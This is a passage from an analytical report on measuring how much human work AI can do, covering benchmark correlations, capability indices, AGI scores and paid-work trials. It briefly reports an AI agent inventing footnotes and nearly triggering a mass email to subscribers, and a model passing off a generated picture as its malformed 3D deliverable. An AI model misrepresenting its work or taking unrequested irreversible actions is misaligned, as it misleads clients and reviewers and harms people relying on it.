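The step from "most tasks" to "all tasks" concerns only the tasks that people do, which are finite in number, full of structure, and a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The no free lunch theorem concerns an average over all possible problems, nearly all of which are random patterns that nobody will ever need to learn. It therefore doesn't rule out a single system that is better than people at every human task, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't say that it does. They propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and could learn useful tasks that people cannot do. This goal is at least as demanding as "all tasks", except that the system may learn a task before it has to do it.

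Negative transfer is a more serious consideration, but mainly when comparing a general AI with a specialized one. A general system might play chess worse than the best chess program and still beat Carlsen. It can also specialize internally, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out, by sending each query to the part of the model best suited to it. Their case for specialization is a reason to expect that different AI systems will often be best at different tasks, but much less of a reason to expect that people will keep an advantage on some of them.

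They propose measuring a system by how quickly it acquires new skills, because a list of skills can always get longer. By that standard, a system with 80% coverage that could learn any remaining task in a week would be closer to doing all tasks than a system with 95% coverage that could not learn the rest. Coverage measures only what a system can do when tested, so two systems with the same coverage may differ greatly in how fast they can learn new tasks.

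## Do scores on different tests rise together?

If a single underlying ability determined how well AI systems do at everything, progress on the tasks they already cover would carry over to the rest. Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of problems with a scoring rule, would also do well on the others. Researchers can check this because developers run the same models on many benchmarks.

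Scores on different tests mostly rise together. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

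In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

### Fitting one score to many tests

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so an early model and a recent one have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on one scale by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

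score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

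Nobody observes capability or difficulty directly, so the fitting program estimates them from the scores. It starts with every *C* and *D* at zero and every slope at 1, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the numbers together to make the squared errors small. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because the benchmarks have models in common. A model scored on both an old benchmark and a new one lets the program compare models scored on only one of them.

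The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale with numbers that are easier to read. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's best score on each benchmark under any settings. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 167.

A single capability score for each model explains, on average, 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks that have tested more than 40 models, and 71% on those that have tested more than 25. The score also predicts a different kind of measurement. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for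 the individual benchmarks they could check.

Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this leftover variation with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at multi-step computer work with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this profile "Claudiness" because it is typical of Claude models.

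### How strong is the common factor?

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Krakauer cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 language models and found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought the factor showed achievement more than intelligence, since it looked like accumulated knowledge. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

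Newer analyses still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, although up to three factors are stronger than random data would produce. Krakauer's figure is 90%, but it comes from 19 models and five benchmarks.

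Part of this agreement arises only because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything. A sample of models released over several years will therefore show high correlations even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations may be inflated for this reason.

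Comparing models of the same age would remove most of this effect. Krakauer does this for four benchmarks and finds that the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually a good deal more. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that models have begun to specialize.

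Testing more models would not solve another problem. The ADeLe Team, a research group that builds ability profiles of AI systems, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, adds no variance, so no factor appears for it. The method therefore misses the tasks that no system can yet do, which matter most for the step from "most" to "all". A strong common factor shows that models have improved together on the tasks where some of them succeed.

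It is also unclear why scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis, is similarly cautious and calls the analogy between models and human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive.

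In the deep world, the remaining tasks would need almost no additional work, whereas in the contingent world somebody has to pay for suitable training data and computing power for each one. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is somewhat better evidence. Even a purely contingent process could cover many tasks if the investment continues, but it would give little reason to expect success on tasks that nobody is paying to improve.

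### Correlation is not superiority

Suppose for the sake of argument that the common factor were perfect. This still would not show that AI is better than people at everything, or even that it soon will be. Here are three imaginary models and an average person:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Average person | 50% | 50% |

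The correlation between the two tests across the models is exactly 1, and one factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model scores above the average person on test A and below the average person on test B. Correlation does not depend on the average score on each test, so raising or lowering every model's score on test B by the same amount would not change the correlation. Even a capability index that ranks these models perfectly could not correctly place the average person among them, because that person scores below all of them on test A and above all of them on test B.

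Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, though the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. The underlying abilities are factors that describe how models differ from one another, while jaggedness compares models with people. The three models in the table differ in only one underlying ability, yet they are very jagged.

The correlation helps with forecasting. If the line continues, a model will match the average person on test B when it scores 90% on test A. But if the average person had scored 70% on test B, a model would need 110% on test A to match them, which is impossible. Models would reach the maximum score on test A before anyone knew whether they would catch up on test B.

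### Profiles of separate abilities

An alternative to a common factor is to decide in advance which abilities matter and measure each one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a score on an index such as the ECI, this ability score doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

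Zhou and colleagues profiled the abilities of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. The newest models scored highest overall, as a common factor would suggest, but some models were ahead of others on one ability and behind them on another. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning depended more on whether the model worked through problems step by step, so a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model could reason fairly well but know rather little. These models are now old, but the result shows that different changes to a model can improve different abilities.

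Their most relevant experiment tested whether a model's successes on some tasks predict its successes on others. A statistical program used only the ratings of demand to estimate the chance that a model would answer each question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and another that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for types of task that were absent from the program's training data, and 75% for entire benchmarks that were absent.

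A model's performance on familiar tests helps predict its performance on new ones, but less well as the new tests become more different. This loss of predictive power was largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute it partly to gaps in the data and expect broader training data to reduce it. However, their new tests were still benchmarks, which resemble one another more than they resemble most work.

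### The ten-ability AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors, also takes its list of abilities from psychology. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of factor analyses of human test scores to group narrow abilities under broad ones. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

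| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

(Fourati's calculation used 58% for GPT-5, a point more than this.)

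The total score rose from 27% to 57% between the two models, with gains in seven of the ten abilities and no change in the other three. Those three account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 is missing. If they stayed where they are and the other seven reached full marks, the total would be 77%. Extending the rise in a straight line would overlook this limit, because the total doesn't show that more than half of the missing points are in abilities that did not improve.

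The lowest score was for storing new long-term memories. These tests check, for example, whether a system remembers what somebody discussed with it yesterday, or keeps using a format it learned earlier in the week. On memory retrieval, both models were fluent but scored zero on avoiding made-up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to give priority to breadth. Doubling the weight of reading and mathematics would raise GPT-5's total to 64%, and doubling the weight of memory storage and speed would lower it to 50%, so moderate changes to the weights don't affect the overall picture. Adding up the scores is more questionable because, as Fourati objected, strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. But a system gets no extra credit for being superhuman at mathematics, so it can reach 100% only by meeting the standard on every ability on the list.

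The list of ten abilities may be incomplete. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that made a requested change and then, when asked, called the change a bad idea. A person with good judgment would have said so before making the change, and it's hard to say which of the ten abilities this failure falls under. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical abilities and specialized professional knowledge, and they don't claim that the score directly predicts automation. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no later ones.

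### How long do weaknesses last?

Some weaknesses have shrunk very quickly. People can solve all the interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The best AI score in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, was 0.50%. On the foundation's like-for-like measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. In half a year, AI went from failing almost completely at this task to largely being able to do it, though people still score higher on that measure.

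Advanced mathematics is a similar case. When Ho and colleagues fitted their scale in late 2025, the hardest benchmarks, including the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, were well above every existing model on it. They suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models had scored well on them. They were probably right. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the Tier 4 problems, compared with about 5% for the best model on the original set in July 2025.

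Other weaknesses lasted longer. GPT-4 and GPT-5, released almost two and a half years apart, both scored zero on memory storage and on several narrower abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, judging which of two notes is higher, and inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. Some of these sound easier than the mathematics that GPT-5 had mastered.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. It mainly interviewed people who believe that scaling language models further could be enough, so the answers come from the more optimistic side of the field. Its report identifies eight limitations, and its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarizes six: hard-to-verify tasks, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

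Parts of this review are now out of date. It gives people the advantage on tasks that take more than a few hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. Those tasks are mostly in software. Most of the experts also thought that AI failed to produce original insights of scientific value. In October 2026, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors, but it would be hard to argue that AI produces nothing original in mathematics.

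Changes in the other four limitations are much harder to judge. AISI illustrates the problem of complex environments with Project Vend, in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine and it failed to make a profit. This is a useful example, but one shop can't show a trend. On adaptability, some of the experts doubted that AGI is possible without continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from experience after its release. This is close to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, so the interviews and cognitive tests point to the same gap.

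The weaknesses that shrank fastest were measured by a clear numerical score, as Wei's observation about easily verified tasks would suggest. There may also be a selection effect, since Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a low score can rise within months, but poor evidence of how long an average weakness lasts. It also doesn't show whether we live in the deep or the contingent world. The scores might have risen because the models became more capable in general, or because developers worked on that type of puzzle.

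### Tasks without tests

Benchmarks exist mainly for tasks that are easy to pose and score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often lack realism, cover far less than the full range of economically useful tasks, and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues measured the bias in their 20 benchmarks. Most did not test spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's minds, and only about 300 of the 16,108 questions were used to measure the latter.

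Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose that 60% of the tasks on a list are easy to test, and that a system can do 95% of those. It can then do at least 57% of the whole list, and as much as 97% if it can also do all the other tasks. The tests alone show that the system can do most of the tasks, but the share it can't do could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. A strong correlation among the tests would not narrow that range, because it describes only the 60% of tasks that are easy to test.

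## Trials on samples of paid work

For tasks that have no standard test, researchers can also give AI systems samples of paid work and ask people in the occupation whether the results are good enough. This is slow and expensive, but it comes much closer to measuring coverage of real tasks than a score on a mathematics test does.

The largest such trial comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 language models on over 6,000 tasks.

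The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, which lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 selected those that a language model could make at least 10% faster, leaving 11,768, or 62.6%. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing everything needed for a written answer. Workers have so far rated answers for 6,648 of the tasks.

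Five models answered each example in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. An answer rated below 7 counts as a failure, even if it would make a useful draft.

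The models produced a usable answer 60% of the time. They at least matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and outperformed one 27% of the time. So they can do "most" of these tasks if a usable answer is enough, but not if they have to outperform the average worker. These averages include small models and older ones, dating back to June 2023. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models available at the time gave usable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

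Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The models only had to produce text, so the 69.0% covers the written side of a mechanic's job and not the repairs themselves.

A 60% success rate also doesn't necessarily mean 60% coverage. AI could do six tasks in ten every time and always fail at the other four, or it could do every task six times out of ten. If a task counts as covered only when AI succeeds at least 95% of the time, coverage is 60% in the first case and zero in the second. The study has at most two examples of each task, which is too few to show which tasks a given model does reliably.

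### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues mainly wanted to know how success depends on the length of a task. They fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*)</sup>)

Here *T* is the time in minutes that a person would need. The slope of −0.27 means that making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points near the average. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to data from METR's original study of time horizons, which consists mostly of software and research tasks, and got a much steeper slope of −1.08. The table compares the two slopes, with the steeper curve placed so that both give the same success rate at 100 minutes.

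| Time a person needs | Slope −0.27 | Slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 55% | 35% |
| 10,000 minutes (four working weeks) | 49% | 16% |

When success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, AI does nearly all short tasks and hardly any long ones. A better model then goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on tasks near the boundary, and barely changes on the rest. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. When success rates fall only gradually, a better model is somewhat better at tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide. They found the rising tide pattern in nearly every job family, and in about half of the families task length made no statistically significant difference. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat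 smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

The wave may be less sudden than its name suggests. Raising a task's chance of success from 10% to 90% means improving the odds 81-fold. The study's figures imply that the odds grow by about half each year, so this would take roughly ten and a half years on the flat curve. On a curve with a slope of −1.08, it would take between 13 and 14 doublings of the task length that AI can handle, or about four and a half years if that length doubled every four months. Workers would have years of warning in both cases, though more on the flat curve.

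It isn't clear why the two slopes differ so much. Mertens and colleagues tested some possible explanations. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Noisy ratings would also flatten it, but about three-quarters of the verdicts would have to be random to turn −1.08 into −0.27. The researchers think it matters more that METR's tasks have definite solutions, while much ordinary work has many acceptable ones.

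The format of the study is another likely cause. A week-long task does not really fit into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer. The researchers argue that the word limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. But the description also removes a good part of the work, because it selects the relevant facts and leaves out the false starts, the waiting and the need to keep track of earlier events. If long tasks lose more of their difficulty this way than short ones, the true curve is steeper than the measured one.

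### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon is the task length at which such a curve crosses 50%. That is convenient to estimate, but few clients would accept work that fails half the time. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 instead of even. With a slope of −1.08, a task has to be about 19 times shorter to improve the odds that much, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. An individual model's curve may be steeper, which would make the drop smaller.

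On the flat curve, the same calculation gives a task more than 100,000 times shorter, which makes no sense for real work. The best models in the MIT study produced usable answers to more than 70% of hour-and-a-half tasks, but they never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate. They report that the feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, but on a nearly flat curve even a tiny improvement in the success rate increases that length greatly.

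A time horizon is therefore most useful where a task's length largely determines its difficulty, as it seems to in software. Even there, it applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline horizons. A model with a headline horizon of five hours might manage only a few minutes of such work.

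### From most of the time to every time

Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent progress continues, the best models in 2030 will give usable answers to most of the tasks in their study 88–97% of the time, depending on task length. The range is 85–96% for answers of average-worker quality and 78–91% for answers of superior quality. They estimate that between 2024 and 2025 the failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

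At a success rate of 97%, someone who delegated twenty tasks a week would still get at least one unusable answer in almost half of all weeks, without knowing which one it was. How long AI would take to become reliable enough to go unchecked depends on how one extends the trend. The middle column of the next table assumes that the failure rate starts at 30% and keeps halving at the measured pace. The last column follows the fitted model, in which the odds of success grow by about half each year. Both columns are calculated from the study's rates and are not forecasts by the researchers.

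| Failure rate falls from 30% to | If it halves every 2.2–2.8 years | If the odds of success grow by half each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3–4 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 11–14 years | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 18–23 years | 14–15 years |

The fitted model implies faster progress than the measured halving times because those were measured on AI systems that still failed fairly often. As success approaches 100%, the model's failure rate halves about every 1.7 years. If AI followed this model from the third quarter of 2025, it would reach 99% success in the mid to late 2030s and 99.9% in the 2040s. Mertens and colleagues similarly say that near-perfect success at average-worker quality is possible by 2035, but they stress the uncertainty. Nobody has data on success rates near 100%, and a different formula could give quite different dates for reaching them.

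These results offer some support for treating "most" as close to "all", but only on the assumption that tasks differ just in length. In the second quarter of 2024, the fitted success rate was 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. At the estimated pace, the long tasks would be little more than two years behind the short ones. On that assumption, AI would reach any chosen level of reliability on the easiest and hardest tasks within a few years of each other. But the fitted success rate falls so slowly with length that length explains rather little. Factors the model leaves out must determine which answers fail. If the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, AI might never reach 99% on those, even while the average kept rising.

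The raters scored only AI answers, so we don't know how often they would have accepted a colleague's answers by the same standard. If they would have accepted 90% of them, AI would surpass people at producing minimally sufficient work long before its own failure rate fell to 1%.

All these figures also leave out the 37.4% of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 screened out, many of them physical. If AI could do none of those, a 97% success rate on the rest would mean success on about 61% of all listed tasks, counting each task once, and a perfect rate would mean 63%. Some of the excluded tasks may be feasible for AI, since GPT-4 is an old model and its screening was only an estimate. But the study's trends cannot be extended to all tasks, because it did not test the excluded ones.

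Progress could be slower than the trend. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound because developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power at the recent rate, and progress in algorithms and hardware may be slowing. Progress could also be faster, since the newest model in the study came out in August 2025 and every model got the same prompt at default settings, with no files to open and no chance to ask questions. Gains have been much quicker in other trials of paid work that used more recent models.

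### Professional work products and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared AI directly with experienced professionals. It covers 44 high-earning occupations in which most of the work is digital, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a task takes them about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager has to quote a price to a buyer of medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into one.

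On 220 of these tasks, other experts in the occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. In the original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

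Work that loses such a comparison is often still usable. When further experts examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. If a model loses half its comparisons and 29% of the losses are unusable, about 85% of its work is usable. But about one piece in 67 is catastrophic, and finding those pieces requires checking all of the work.

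Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long this checking takes. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than the professional. But if the professional reviews every result and redoes the task whenever the AI's version isn't better than their own, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With GPT-4o, which won only an eighth of its comparisons, the same process was slower than working alone. Even if GPT-5 won every comparison, the review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. At these review times, most of the potential time saving therefore comes only when AI is reliable enough for people to stop reviewing its work. Review times would probably fall with practice.

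*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects, drawn from samples of past work bought from freelancers. They include animated advertisements, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. An AI succeeds on a project if at least two of three judges find that its work is as good as the freelancer's or better, and that a reasonable client would accept it.

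The best system at launch, in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and by October Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. The top two differ by only one project out of 240, with 51 successes against 50, so their order isn't meaningful.

The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index grew about tenfold in a year, and on GDPval they roughly tripled in less than half a year. In the MIT trend, the odds grow by half each year. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better conditions, since the newer models get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticizes the work before submission. But people who use AI for real work would also want good tools, so the gain still reflects what AI can do in practice. The faster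 growth on these two tests makes it hard to accept the MIT projection as an upper bound.

### Why 74% and 21% can both be right

| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | A written answer of up to 700 words | Usually a document, spreadsheet or slides | Everything the client ordered |
| Sample | 6,648 tasks | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them in the published comparisons | 240 projects |
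| Time a person needs | 2.75 hours (median) | 7 hours (average) | 11.5 hours (median), 28.9 (average) |
| Success | Usable without edits | As good as an expert's work | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
| Recent best result | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

Results from the Remote Labor Index give little support to the obvious explanation for the gap, that AI fails at these projects because they are long. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, and finished in minutes some digital art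 and coding that would take a person hours. The pattern is uncertain because there were so few successes to analyse.

The number of parts in a project doesn't seem to explain the failures either, although 85% success on each of ten independent parts would mean completing 20% of projects, close to the actual score. Longer projects presumably have more parts, so they would fail more often if this were the explanation, and they don't seem to.

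The medium is a better explanation. GDPval consists largely of research and writing. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index (RLI) leans towards multimedia because judges must be able to see or hear the result, and that current models are weaker at multimedia than at text. In the early tests, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* attributed 45.6% of failures to poor quality, some of it childlike, and 35.7% to incomplete work such as truncated videos. The successes were mostly in audio, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, along with an attractive picture from an image generator that was supposed to show the model.

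That picture also shows why the choice of judge matters. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file, and AI judges are poor at operating such software. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where it agreed with human judges that about 3% of projects succeeded. It then put the success rate at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges put them at 6.25% and 8.33%. An automated coverage figure can therefore be most misleading on the tasks AI can't yet do, because the AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI doing the work.

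Human verdicts aren't perfect either. Experts on GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with over 94% for the judges of the Remote Labor Index. Agreement was probably lower on GDPval because its experts had to choose the better of two competent documents, while most failures on the Remote Labor Index are easy to see.

Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of all work, or even of all digital work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. It excludes work that involves dealing with clients, work that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some work that its viewing software couldn't display. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The 74% and the 21% therefore measure coverage of two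 different sets of tasks, and both sets omit many of the tasks most likely to remain beyond AI's abilities.

### Do such trials predict the takeover of jobs?

Epoch AI has argued that even good samples of paid work predict automation poorly. In February 2026, its newsletter noted that AI had reached parity with professionals on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. It attributed this gap to benchmarks needing clean, self-contained tasks when real work is messy.

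The muted effects are not strong evidence for this, because they would also occur if AI could do the work but firms were slow to adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues chose to measure capability for that reason, citing electricity and computers, which took decades to spread. One of their experiments supports Epoch AI's view better. They shortened the GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts because it struggled to work out the context, even though they gave more guidance than an employee often gets.

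To get closer to real work, the Epoch AI researcher who wrote the newsletter tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's. The second was to write an article from survey data he supplied. Even after about forty comments over two rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's draft had so many small faults that he preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's agent managed the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point it hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

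He gave AI a 5–10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and thought the odds would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. His evidence is limited to three tasks, which he picked because they were difficult, and he spent no more than an hour on each. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But unlike the muted economic effects, these were failures of ability. Two of the three results looked fine at first glance, so a hurried judge might have passed them.

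Brand and Burnham, also at Epoch AI, expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on these benchmarks. They think that if AI reached the maximum score, professionals would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. This would greatly change how people work without eliminating their jobs.

The tasks in a job can also change as AI takes some of them over. The newsletter gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, for which the staff write questions in advance. If Claude wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the conversation, which nobody would have thought to put in the sample. The researcher expects such shifts to go surprisingly far, though not forever. He warns that a forecast that equates a job with one known task will usually be too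 early.

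## AI in use, and the limit set by the remaining tasks

Outside trials, companies and their employees, rather than researchers, decide what work to give AI, and they now use it enough for others to measure that use. Published figures for the share of work that AI covers range from 94% to zero. Some count tasks that AI could help with, some count tasks that people bring to it, and some count only work that it finishes alone.

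### What AI could help with and what people use it for

Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could make it much faster. A widely used score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives a task 1 point if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, half a point if that would take extra software, and none otherwise. By this measure, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) puts exposure at 94% in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration. A person who works twice as fast still spends half the original time on the task, so a high score is not evidence that AI could do the job alone.

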